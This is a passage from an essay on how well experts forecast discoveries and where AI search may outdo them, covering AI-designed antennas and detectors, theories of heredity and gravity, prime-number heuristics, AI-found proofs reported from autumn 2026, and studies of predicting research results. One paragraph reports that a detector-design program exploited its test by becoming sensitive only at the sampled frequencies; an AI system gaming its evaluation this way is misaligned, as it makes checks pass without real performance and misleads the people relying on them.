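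The engineers limited the search to a promising family of shapes. At first, they required four identical arms, which could branch. After NASA changed the satellites' orbit, that symmetrical shape would have left a blind spot directly overhead, so they switched to a single unbranched wire and had a new design within a month. SpaceRef wrote that it resembled a bent paperclip.

A contractor had already designed an antenna by conventional methods. In tests on a model of the satellite, a pair of the contractor's antennas reached 38% efficiency and a pair of computer-evolved antennas reached 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months of work, compared with five for the contractor's. According to Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, it became the first computer-evolved hardware in space when it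 was launched in March 2006. One contractor's design is a modest standard of comparison, but the engineers also confirmed that the evolved antenna worked by measuring it in a test chamber. The measurements did not explain why those particular bends were good ones.

The gravitational-wave detectors of Krenn and colleagues, published in 2025, are a harder test of human designers. The physicist Aephraim Steinberg points out in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that thousands of people had been thinking deeply about the existing detector, LIGO, for 40 years. Ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts, not counting choices of reflectivity and spacing.

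Krenn and colleagues simulated a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to a few hundred adjustable numbers, rather than testing the layouts one by one. Making a mirror perfectly transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the program could move from one layout to another through small adjustments, checking whether each was an improvement. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, or roughly 170 years on a single processor.

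They compared the results with Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO. They first had a computer tune more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each type of signal, so that a new design could outperform it only by having a better layout. The best design for studying the aftermath of a collision between neutron stars was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. It could therefore detect the same event 4.1 times as far away, which means it would cover about 69 (4.1³) times the volume of space.

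These gains exist only in simulation. *Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Adhikari's Caltech Experimental Gravity group, gives a lower figure of about 50 for the extra space. The group also lists noise sources that the simulations left out, such as heat in the mirrors' suspensions, and warns that including them might change which layouts are best. Some parts would have to be accurate to about 0.1%. Adhikari estimates that the program's ideas would have improved LIGO by only 10 to 15% had they been available when it was built.

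Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that he would have called one of the designs ridiculous if his students had brought it to him. His team took months to understand it. The program had added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulates before reaching the sensor. The team concluded that this probably reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. There are more than 50 designs, and the team has analysed only several of the best in detail. When the team simplified the least intuitive of the three designs it published in full, that design's sensitivity halved.

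Krenn's group had an even clearer success with a smaller experiment. Its software searched for a way to entangle two particles of light that had never met. Entangling particles links their properties, so that measuring one tells you about the other. Physicists had known one way to do this since 1993. The software found a simpler one, which Krenn was convinced must be wrong until his team analysed it mathematically. In December 2024 a group in China reported that they had built it and that it worked.

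Better tools can make AI designs easier to understand. According to Scientific American, Krenn and colleagues needed days or weeks to understand designs from an early program called MELVIN, but understood those from its successor almost immediately. Searches are also getting faster. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) trained a neural network to imitate a slow simulator, and found better detectors within hours than direct optimisation found in five days. It then used the simulator to check the network's proposed designs. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which can also handle discrete choices, such as which material to use.

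A program can exploit the test even in a simulation. When Krenn and colleagues measured sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, the program produced detectors that were very sensitive at those frequencies and poor in between. The evolved radio exploited its test in much the same way, but here the physicists could find the problem by checking more frequencies.

### Whether reliable fields leave less room

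In an online discussion about superintelligence, one participant suggested that an AI would have the smallest advantage in the fields whose predictions are already most reliable. The participant reasoned that if physicists predict well, human minds and tools must suit physics, leaving less to improve. By this reasoning, an AI should gain more in social science, where people struggle to find causes in huge, messy datasets.

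Reliable theory leaves AI little room to outdo people at some tasks. Astronomers can already predict the times of next year's solar eclipses to within a few seconds, and a superintelligence could add little that anyone would notice. But finding a good design is a different task from predicting what a given design will do. Physicists could calculate the performance of any detector layout they were shown, yet they missed more than 50 better ones. Krenn and colleagues say their method needs an enormous search space, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clear goal. Reliable theory makes the simulator possible, so it can give a machine more room to outdo people at design.

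The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave in atoms and molecules. Physicists have known it since 1926, and it is extremely reliable, but solving it exactly is usually infeasible. A water molecule has ten electrons, and each needs three coordinates, so recording the solution at just ten values of every coordinate would take 10^30 numbers. Chemists have approximations that work very well for water but much less well for copper oxides, where the electrons affect one another strongly. A solver with better approximations could discover a great deal without changing the equation.

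Research on human experts gives a further reason to doubt the rule. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions whose experts perform well or badly. Those who perform well include astronomers, physicists, mathematicians and chess masters, who all get clear and repeated feedback. Chess masters are as reliable as human experts get, yet computers play far better than they do. A forecaster can therefore infer very little about how much better anyone could be from the fact that experts outperform novices.

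Poor prediction doesn't always mean there is room for improvement, either. That depends on why a field's experts make mistakes. Stockbrokers and intelligence analysts, who are on Shanteau's other list, may do badly because they get too little feedback, in which case an AI with more data could beat them, or because nobody could predict the events they deal with. The same essay discusses weather forecasts, in which small measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless, and cites the view of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that long-term political forecasts are impossible. But it also describes amateurs who beat professional intelligence analysts at forecasting events some months ahead, so the analysts had not reached the limit of what could be predicted.

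### Theories nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) gives a reason to doubt that the known laws will stay as they are. Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals. This is a good way to find the truth only if the true theory is among those they have thought of. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of a theory that later scientists accepted, even though it fitted the evidence of the day about as well as their own. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

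Stanford's most detailed cases are 19th-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin thought that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive cells and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that a mother and daughter might have similar noses because both grew from the same inherited material, without the mother's nose contributing anything.

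To explain why Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions, astronomers considered an unseen planet, a ring of small bodies, and a slight change to Newton's law. In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that the predicted orbit would match observations if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Nobody in Le Verrier's time proposed anything like Einstein's theory, in which mass curves space and time, although it agrees with everything they had observed.

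If people are still missing theories of this kind, a stronger mind might think of some and act on them, and nobody could list in advance what it could then do. This adds a mechanism to the historical argument for strong uncontainability. Stanford's claim is about what human theorists fail to imagine, and an AI need not share their blind spots.

Scientific realists, who hold that successful theories are at least roughly true, reply that new theories keep most of what made the old ones work. Einstein's equations give almost the same answers as Newton's when gravity is weak and speeds are low, so engineers can still use Newton's to plan most of a spacecraft's route. Carnot's limit is an even better example for them. Carnot believed heat was a fluid that passed through an engine without being used up. Physicists abandoned the fluid theory in the mid-19th century but kept the limit and found a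 sounder argument for it.

Some realists add that scientists have done most of their work in the last few decades, so today's best theories have passed far more tests than those in Stanford's examples. Stanford answers that modern scientists may explore fewer alternatives than their predecessors did, because they depend on grants and their peers' approval. He also objects that realists choose which parts of an old theory mattered after seeing which parts survived. In 1880, for example, most physicists would have been certain that light needed a medium, the ether, to travel through, but their successors discarded it.

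The realist reply justifies trusting a well-tested limit. Any new theory has to agree with existing measurements, including two centuries of measurements on heat engines, so it will almost certainly still forbid the engine that gets 800 joules out of 1,000. The reply gives much less reason to trust a forecast that depends on a complete list of possibilities, as Kelvin's did, or that applies a law under untested conditions.

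A forecaster cannot judge how much a missing theory matters from the size of the error it would correct. In 1859 the only sign that Newton's law of gravitation was wrong was a discrepancy of 38 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit, which had no practical effect. Engineers now have to correct the clocks on navigation satellites by about 38 microseconds a day for relativity, the theory that explained the discrepancy. Light travels 11 kilometres in that time, so an uncorrected clock would add another 11 kilometres of error each day to a receiver's measured distance from the satellite.

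## Mathematics: guessing what is true and where the proof lies

Mathematicians choose the axioms they reason from, so a correct proof stays correct, whereas physicists sometimes discover that a law they relied on was wrong. Experts usually have an opinion on whether a conjecture is true before anyone proves it, and some also have an opinion on how the proof will go. Forecasters can score both opinions once there is a proof. AI systems settled many famous problems in the autumn of 2026, so forecasters now have many such opinions to score.

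### Treating primes as if they were random

Mathematicians often believe a statement long before they can prove it, because they have a heuristic argument that makes it plausible. One of the most successful heuristics treats the prime numbers as if they occurred at random.

Primes get rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, ln x is 13.8, so about one number in 14 is prime. In the random model, each number x has a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, independently of all the others.

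Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If x being prime were independent of x + 2 being prime, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln x)², or about 1 in 191 near a million. Adding up these probabilities up to 100 million gives about 333,500 pairs. The true number is 440,312, so this first estimate is almost a quarter too low.

It goes wrong because x and x + 2 are related. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, which doubles their chance of being twin primes. Multiples of 3 have the opposite effect. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For x and x + 2 the probability is only 1/3, because x has to leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. In general, each odd prime p multiplies it by (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)², and all the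 corrections together come to 2 × 0.75 × 0.9375 × … ≈ 1.3203. G. H. Hardy and John Littlewood published the resulting formula in 1923:

number of twin prime pairs up to N ≈ 1.3203 × ∫₂ᴺ dx/(ln x)²

For N = 100 million the formula gives 440,368, which is 56 too many, an error of about one part in 8,000. Hardy and Littlewood could therefore estimate how many twin primes there are below a given number, even though they could not prove that there are infinitely many.

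Without the corrections, the random model would also imply that infinitely many pairs of consecutive whole numbers are both prime, when 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Anyone using the heuristic therefore has to know which facts about primes to add to the model.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis in similar terms. A million tosses of a fair coin typically give a number of heads within 500 or so of half a million. The random model predicts about 5,762,209 primes up to 100 million, with a typical error of about 2,300. The true number is 5,761,455, which is 754 lower. The Riemann hypothesis amounts to the claim that the gap between the predicted and true counts never grows much faster than the square root of the number counted up to, as with coin tosses. Anyone who trusted the random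 model would therefore have expected the hypothesis to be true.

Bernhard Riemann stated it differently in 1859. His zeta function takes and returns complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Its zeros are the inputs for which it returns 0. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, each zero adds a wave to the count of primes, and a larger real part makes the wave grow faster. Riemann thought it very probable that all these zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on the so-called critical line.

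### When calculation points the wrong way

The usual estimate for the number of primes up to x adds up the probabilities 1/ln x. In 1914, Littlewood proved that the actual count overtakes this estimate infinitely often. The estimate is a little too high at 100 million and at every other large number anyone had checked by then, so it was natural to expect that it always would be. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (Connes, 2026) notes that Littlewood's proof overturned earlier expectations of a simple rule. The count stays below the estimate up to at least 10^19, and the first place where mathematicians know it gets ahead is near 1.4 × 10^316.

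The estimate is usually too high because it in effect counts some squares of primes as well as primes. Each of Riemann's waves is smaller than this excess, but there are infinitely many of them, and very occasionally enough peak together to outweigh it and make the estimate too low.

The Mertens conjecture misled people for longer. It concerns a total over the numbers from 1 to n, leaving out any with a repeated prime factor. Each remaining number counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For n = 10, the total is −1. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that beyond n = 1 the total always stays between −√n and √n. The conjecture holds for every n up to 10^16, but in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved it false without finding an n at which it fails.

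Here a random model leads to the right answer, but for partly wrong reasons. If a coin toss decided each +1 or −1, the total would lie outside the range about a fifth of the time. A forecaster who used this model would have correctly rejected the conjecture, but would have wrongly expected it to fail almost immediately.

Even if a computer confirms a conjecture for every number up to 10^16 (ten thousand trillion), the results may reveal very little about what happens for larger numbers. Some quantities in number theory grow about as slowly as ln(ln n), which is only 3.6 when n is 10^16.

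### How fast can anyone multiply?

Beliefs about the best possible algorithm have a worse record. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers multiplies each digit of one by each digit of the other, which takes n² small multiplications. People believed for millennia that this was the fastest method, according to *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026). At a Moscow seminar in 1960, the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov presented his conjecture that every method needs about n² steps. He apparently reasoned that if a faster method existed, somebody would already have found it. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster method within about a week.

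To multiply 32 by 21, the school method needs four products of single digits: 3 × 2, 3 × 1, 2 × 2 and 2 × 1. Karatsuba's method needs only three:

- 3 × 2 = 6, which gives the hundreds.
- 2 × 1 = 2, which gives the units.
- (3 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 15, which is the sum of all four of the school method's products.

Subtracting 6 and 2 from 15 leaves 7, which gives the tens. The answer is 600 + 70 + 2 = 672.

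The trick saves one multiplication in four, and it also works when each "digit" is itself a long number, so it can save a quarter of the work again at every level. Multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers takes 1,048,576 small multiplications by the school method and about 59,000 by Karatsuba's. In general, his method takes about n^1.585 steps for two n-digit numbers.

In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reduced this to about n log n log log n, and guessed that n log n was the limit. In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published an algorithm that reached n log n. Harvey writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that people widely believed this was the best possible. They believed it because nobody had found anything faster, and because Peyman Afshani and colleagues had proved in 2019 that circuits for multiplication need about n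 log n parts if a well-known conjecture about sending data through networks is true.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2^−182. It refutes both the conjecture about networks and the belief about multiplication. Constant factors aside, it would save about one step in 10^54 on a number with 10^80 digits. Harvey nevertheless calls the improvement enormous. For any positive ε, the saving eventually exceeds all the progress made between 1971 and 2021 as n grows.

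*What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) explains how fast multiplication works. The algorithm first finds the column totals from long multiplication. For 1234 × 5678 these are 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns them into 7,006,652. To find the totals, the algorithm uses the fast Fourier transform to convert each number's digits into another list, chosen so that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and converting the result back gives the column totals. These conversions take up most of the computation.

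OpenAI's algorithm arranges the list as a grid with many dimensions, each a different prime number of positions long, and does a small Fourier transform along every dimension. Programmers have known for decades how to do this one dimension at a time. The new algorithm does matching steps in all the dimensions at once, which turns much of the work into a large batch of simpler operations called Walsh transforms. It then shares work between these transforms, so together they need slightly fewer operations than they would separately.

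Vitalik calls algorithms like this "galactic" because they are only useful for absurdly large inputs, and he adds that this one is no longer the best known. Its ingredients were familiar, though, and Harvey had spent years on the problem. Vitalik writes that after two weeks of hard work, with an AI model explaining the paper to him, he understood only a small part of it.

Kolmogorov's guess and the belief in n log n both rested largely on failed human searches. Such failures are good evidence about what people will find next, but weaker evidence about what a better searcher will find. They can mislead even when the next searcher is human, as Karatsuba's discovery shows.

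### Expert belief and the results of autumn 2026

The multiplication algorithm was one of more than 370 results that OpenAI released on the same day, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published others in November. Some of these results settled questions on which experts had recorded their opinions.

Most mathematicians had long thought the Riemann hypothesis was true. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes it as a statement that everyone believed and nobody could prove. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

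Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that VP ≠ VNP, a claim that concerns two numbers calculated from a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below them, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are quick ways to calculate the determinant of a large grid, but the best known methods for the permanent take roughly twice as many steps with each extra row. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved on 23 November that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the grid's size.

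He also reports that the two companies had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had built many other results. The hypothesis concerned the same kind of list of conditions as Håstad's theorem on approximation. Under the hypothesis, the number of steps needed to find out whether all the conditions can be satisfied together grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no choices.

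Many researchers also overestimated how fast two n × n grids of numbers, known as matrices, can be multiplied. The school method takes about n³ steps, and Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969. OpenAI found a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October, and proved in November that no method can have a lower exponent. Many researchers had expected the exponent to fall to 2, the lowest possible value given that writing down the answer takes n² steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of this. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that the result contradicts a long-standing conjecture.

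Experts were less committed on the Fourier transform, which also splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about N log N operations for N samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes whether the factor log N is needed as a long-open question. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that about N√(log N) operations are necessary and sufficient in the standard theoretical model, in which each operation combines two earlier values.

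| Question | Expert belief beforehand | What AI systems proved | Was the belief right? | Source for the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | True | True | Yes | Yates |
| VP ≠ VNP | True | True | Yes | Aaronson |
| Steps needed to multiply two n-digit numbers | About n log n | Slightly fewer | No | Harvey |
| Exponent for multiplying matrices | 2 | 9/4 | No | Aaronson |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | True | False | No | Aaronson |
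| Operations needed for a Fourier transform | Unsettled | About N√(log N) | No settled belief | Maier |

Experts were wrong about three of the five questions on which they had a clear belief. This understates how well they guess, because surprising results get more attention. Harvey writes that most of the other startling results in OpenAI's October release "were at least supposed to be true".

Even the full release contains only problems that the AI solved, so it leaves out wrong beliefs about unsolved ones. Similarly, nobody could have counted the Mertens conjecture as an error before it was disproved in 1985. Some mistakes are also easier to expose than others. One fast algorithm refutes the belief that none exists, but confirming that belief requires a proof that covers every possible algorithm. Lists of solved problems may therefore overrepresent cases where experts underestimated what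 was possible. Aaronson was even more surprised by the proof that the matrix exponent exceeds 2 than by the exponent's value, because he had not expected such a proof to be much easier than settling whether P = NP.

The support for these beliefs also differed. The random model supported the Riemann hypothesis, as did the trillions of zeros people had calculated, all on the critical line, and André Weil's proof of a close analogue in the 1940s. Aaronson had doubted that the matrix exponent was 2 because he saw no strong argument for that value or any larger one. A forecaster might have done better by asking colleagues for their reasons than by counting how many of them agreed.

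Some of these beliefs also depend on one another. Aaronson had put the probability that P ≠ NP at 97%. He lowered it to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. The small changes make sense because the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP and could easily be false even if P ≠ NP is true.

### Where experts were looking for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

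Believing the Riemann hypothesis gave people little idea of how to prove it. In July 2024, Quanta Magazine's *‘Sensational’ Proof Delivers New Insights Into Prime Numbers* reported that mathematicians had no idea how to do so. But they had places to look, which Connes's survey, dated 5 February 2026, recorded nine months before the proof.

Connes covers 165 years of attempts and groups the theories that grew out of them under seven headings:

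- Spectral theory, in which the zeros would be something like the natural frequencies of a vibrating object.
- Algebraic and arithmetic geometry, which includes Weil's proof of the analogue.
- Automorphic forms, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry, and the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures connecting them to number theory.
- Random matrices and quantum chaos, because the gaps between zeros follow the same statistics as certain large random grids of numbers.
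- Noncommutative geometry, Connes's own field.
- p-adic and motivic functions, which are relatives of the zeta function.
- Large-scale computation.

He also mentions a catalogue of more than 100 statements that are true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is, and warns that people trying to prove the hypothesis easily get drawn into working on them.

Connes proposed his own route to a proof, using only mathematics that Riemann knew. From just the first few primes, he calculated approximations to the first 50 zeros. The best was accurate to about 3 × 10^−55 and the worst to about 10^−3. He also proved that approximations of this kind lie exactly on the critical line. If he could show that they converge to the true zeros as he includes more primes, the Riemann hypothesis would follow. He put the probability of such good agreement arising by chance at about 10^−1235, but accepted that the route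 might still meet serious obstacles. The agreement was excellent evidence that his approximations worked, but much weaker evidence that anyone could prove they always would.

In August 2026 a research version of Claude made progress on a related question, which is how many of the zeros can be proved to lie on the critical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% do, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Anthropic had asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. It soon gave up on that and tried 650 other ideas that failed before finding one that worked. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. The mathematician James Maynard told the magazine there was "no pathway for any of these approaches" to prove it.

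Alpöge announced the full proof about three months later. Maynard may well have been right, since he was talking about particular approaches and the proof took another route. The magazine made a broader claim and overlooked that the result was evidence about the AI as well as the problem. An AI that could find a new idea about the zeta function in August was more likely to find a different one by November.

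Another warning came in October, when OpenAI's release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far any zero can be from the critical line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one used hidden connections between old ones. It relied partly on techniques developed by two of the number theorists who later helped to explain it. At dinner on 19 November, somebody asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the full hypothesis was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. He learned of Alpöge's proof the next morning.

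### How the proof goes

Alpöge's proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov studied equations such as y² = x³ + 1 in finite number systems, where arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. In a system with q numbers, such an equation has roughly q solutions, and this estimate is off by at most a fixed multiple of √q. That bound is Weil's analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, and Stepanov found a simpler way to prove it.

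His method is to build a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution. For example, (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2, so its zero there has multiplicity 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with multiplicity. If such a polynomial is zero ten times over at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. The method depends on making the multiplicity high without raising the degree too much.

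Ordinary whole numbers have nothing that obviously corresponds to multiplicity. Mathematicians test a polynomial for multiplicity by differentiating it, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number in a way that would serve the same purpose. Alpöge looked for a substitute among automorphic forms. He steered the work to a setting where a simple version of Stepanov's trick carried over, and Claude then went well beyond what he could follow.

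According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns an automorphic form with one kind of symmetry into one with another kind, preserving some of the information about numbers. Each lift acts like one more unit of multiplicity. The number of lifts grows like the square root of the range of numbers under study, so an argument about primes up to a million would use about 1,000 lifts.

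*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the computer code, divides the rest into steps that are easier to follow. The proof uses the chains, among other tools, to show that a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x stays below roughly √x throughout some very long stretches of numbers, which can start as late as one likes. A zero to the right of the critical line would add a wave to the sum that eventually broke this limit, so no such zero exists. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so none lie to the left either.

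Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A draft in ordinary prose had passed 250,000 pages. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from beginning to end. Yates compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37, but professional commentators could follow that move once they had seen the rest of the game. The computer checks established that the proof was right well before people understood it. The proof follows entirely from Lean's standard axioms, so it is an example of better search rather than causes unknown to people.

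### How much of the proof the survey anticipated

The proof draws on at least three of Connes's seven headings. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gave his first impression that the proof used the full power of the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry. Maier's list of ingredients adds Iwasawa theory, which Connes puts under the same heading as p-adic functions. A random pick from the seven headings in February would therefore have had at least a 3 in 7 chance of naming something the proof uses.

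Naming the fields a proof will draw on is an easy test, however. Thousands of people have worked in arithmetic geometry and automorphic forms, and knowing that the proof would use them would not have led anyone to chain theta lifts. Experts also knew of Weil's analogue and had hoped for decades to carry some version of its proof over to the whole numbers, but they lacked the step that made the analogy work. Connes himself pursued a different route.

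Experts' guesses about methods for other problems have a mixed record too. Ketan Mulmuley's Geometric Complexity Theory programme aimed to prove a version of VP ≠ VNP by studying the symmetries of the permanent and the determinant. Aaronson reports that neither company's proof uses it. As far as he could tell, both proofs compress the calculation in a complicated way and then finish with diagonalisation. Georg Cantor used this technique in 1891 to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. He constructed a sequence that differed from the first on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. Complexity theorists had known the technique since their field began.

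OpenAI's October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a large group of problems it is hard to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those existing methods give. Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes messages about the proof from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards one for as long as he had known her. The proof uses a code, a way of representing information with enough redundancy to reveal errors. Researchers had several codes in mind for the proof, but the AI invented a new one, which Moshkovitz called "some alien craziness". She still thought a more natural code might work.

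Experts foresaw the method in at least one case. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that it can. Tao writes that they used one of the expected methods, finding an approximate solution by computer and then proving that an exact solution lies close to it.

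Tao's phrase "one of the expected paths" implies there were others, so he isn't saying that experts had agreed on the right one. People also helped choose the path. An AI working with mathematicians who favour a certain approach is more likely to try it, which can make the experts look better at prediction than they are. The same applies to Alpöge's preference for an argument like Stepanov's. Experts' guesses about methods will probably be less accurate when an AI works without their guidance.

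### From guessing truth to guessing methods

Mathematicians can collect evidence that a statement is true without making any progress towards a proof. They can calculate examples, compare the statement with a random model, or see whether a similar statement holds in a simpler setting. Most of this evidence gives little indication of where a proof lies. The Hardy–Littlewood formula predicts the number of twin primes below 100 million to within one part in 8,000, but counting more twin primes would not show how to prove the formula. Weil's theorem was unusual in providing both a reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis and a model for proving it.

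Believing that something is impossible also affects where people look. Mathematicians who wrongly thought that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes on the order of n² steps had little reason to search for a faster method. An AI that spends time on questions people consider closed may surprise them most often there.

Good evidence that a conjecture is true does not guarantee that it has a proof. Connes points out that the Riemann hypothesis belongs to a class of statements in which, as Kurt Gödel showed, some are true but cannot be proved. Suppose a forecaster in early 2026 had been 98% sure that the hypothesis was true, 90% sure that it had a proof if it was true, and 30% sure that an AI would find a proof within a year if one existed. The chance of an AI proof within the year would then have been 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 26%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the last two numbers,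 and the evidence from random models and calculated zeros has little bearing on them.

An expert's guess about a method is also hard to refute. Connes's approach may still lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Moshkovitz's more natural code may still give a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A theorem can have many proofs and a solver needs only one, so experts can be right that a method would work and still be wrong about which method an AI will use.

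## How well researchers pick the ideas that will work

Guesses about experiments are easier to score than guesses about proofs. When somebody has run two competing methods on the same tests, a forecaster can read descriptions of the methods, guess which did better and then check the result. This is an easy form of location prediction, because the forecaster chooses between two candidates and doesn't have to think of either.

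### Experts and a trained model

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers. A pair might be two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot, which means getting it to break its safety rules. Each paper had compared the two ideas on at least three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and the winner was the idea that did better on more of them. Wen's team gave 45 pairs, without the results, to 25 researchers who work on language models and similar software. Five researchers who knew the topic judged each pair, taking nine minutes on average.

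The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about what coin tosses would get. Using only the best-scoring expert on each of the five topics raised this to 60%, which Wen and colleagues treat as a ceiling on human performance. But choosing the best scorer afterwards raises the figure by chance alone. If all 25 experts had tossed coins, the best of the five on each topic would have averaged about 69%.

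With only 45 pairs, a panel that was right 60% of the time in the long run would still score 48.9% or less in about 9% of tests. The experts may therefore have had some skill, but probably not much.

Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%). Random guessing would do at least as well about 4% of the time. On the full set of 1,585 test pairs, the model scored 77%, which is far too high to be luck. Every test pair included at least one idea that appeared after the model's original training data ended.

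Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored only about 52%, even with the same papers to read, so most of the trained version's skill came from seeing 6,000 outcomes. A researcher who studied one such comparison every working day would need about 24 years to see as many. Versions trained to write out their reasoning before answering scored 48%. The successful version picked winners without giving any reasons that people could learn from.

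The model might have used a shortcut, such as always choosing the newer idea, since new methods usually win in the papers that introduce them. But it did about as well when the older idea had won. It was less accurate when the winner was the simpler or less specialised idea, though still better than chance. Wen and colleagues accept that there may be shortcuts they didn't find.

They also tested the model on 33 unpublished pairs, each comparing a new idea with an existing method. The model got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later found that small models with this kind of training could match or beat much larger models without it.

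### What a score of 60% is worth

Suppose a laboratory can test only one idea from each pair. If its staff pick the better idea 60% of the time, they will do so in about 60 of 100 pairs, compared with about 50 if they tossed a coin. That improvement matters when each test takes weeks.

The same skill helps much less when there are many candidates. Suppose the staff compare eight ideas in a knockout contest, and the best idea has a 60% chance of winning each comparison. It will win all three rounds with probability 0.6³, or about 22%, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. With 1,024 ideas there are ten rounds, and the best idea's chance of winning them all falls to 0.6%. Even with a 77% chance per comparison, it would win the contest only about 7% of the time. Real judges would do somewhat better, because some of the competing ideas would be obviously bad. But search spaces often contain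 far more than 1,024 candidates, and the staff can't pick the best one unless somebody has thought of it.

### Recognising real results in neuroscience

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, a test based on recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each question pairs an original abstract with a version that has the same background and methods but different findings. Neuroscientists chose the version they thought was real. For the language models, the researchers measured how predictable each version's text was for each model and counted the more predictable one as its choice. The models averaged about 81% correct and the neuroscientists about 63%. Both were right more often when they were more confident.

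The models' success is weaker evidence of foresight than it first seemed. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models also did very well after training on text in reverse order. Such a model processes the findings before the methods that produced them, so it can hardly be reasoning from an experiment to its result as a neuroscientist would. Wen and colleagues call the task easy because even a small model scores above 80% with some extra training.

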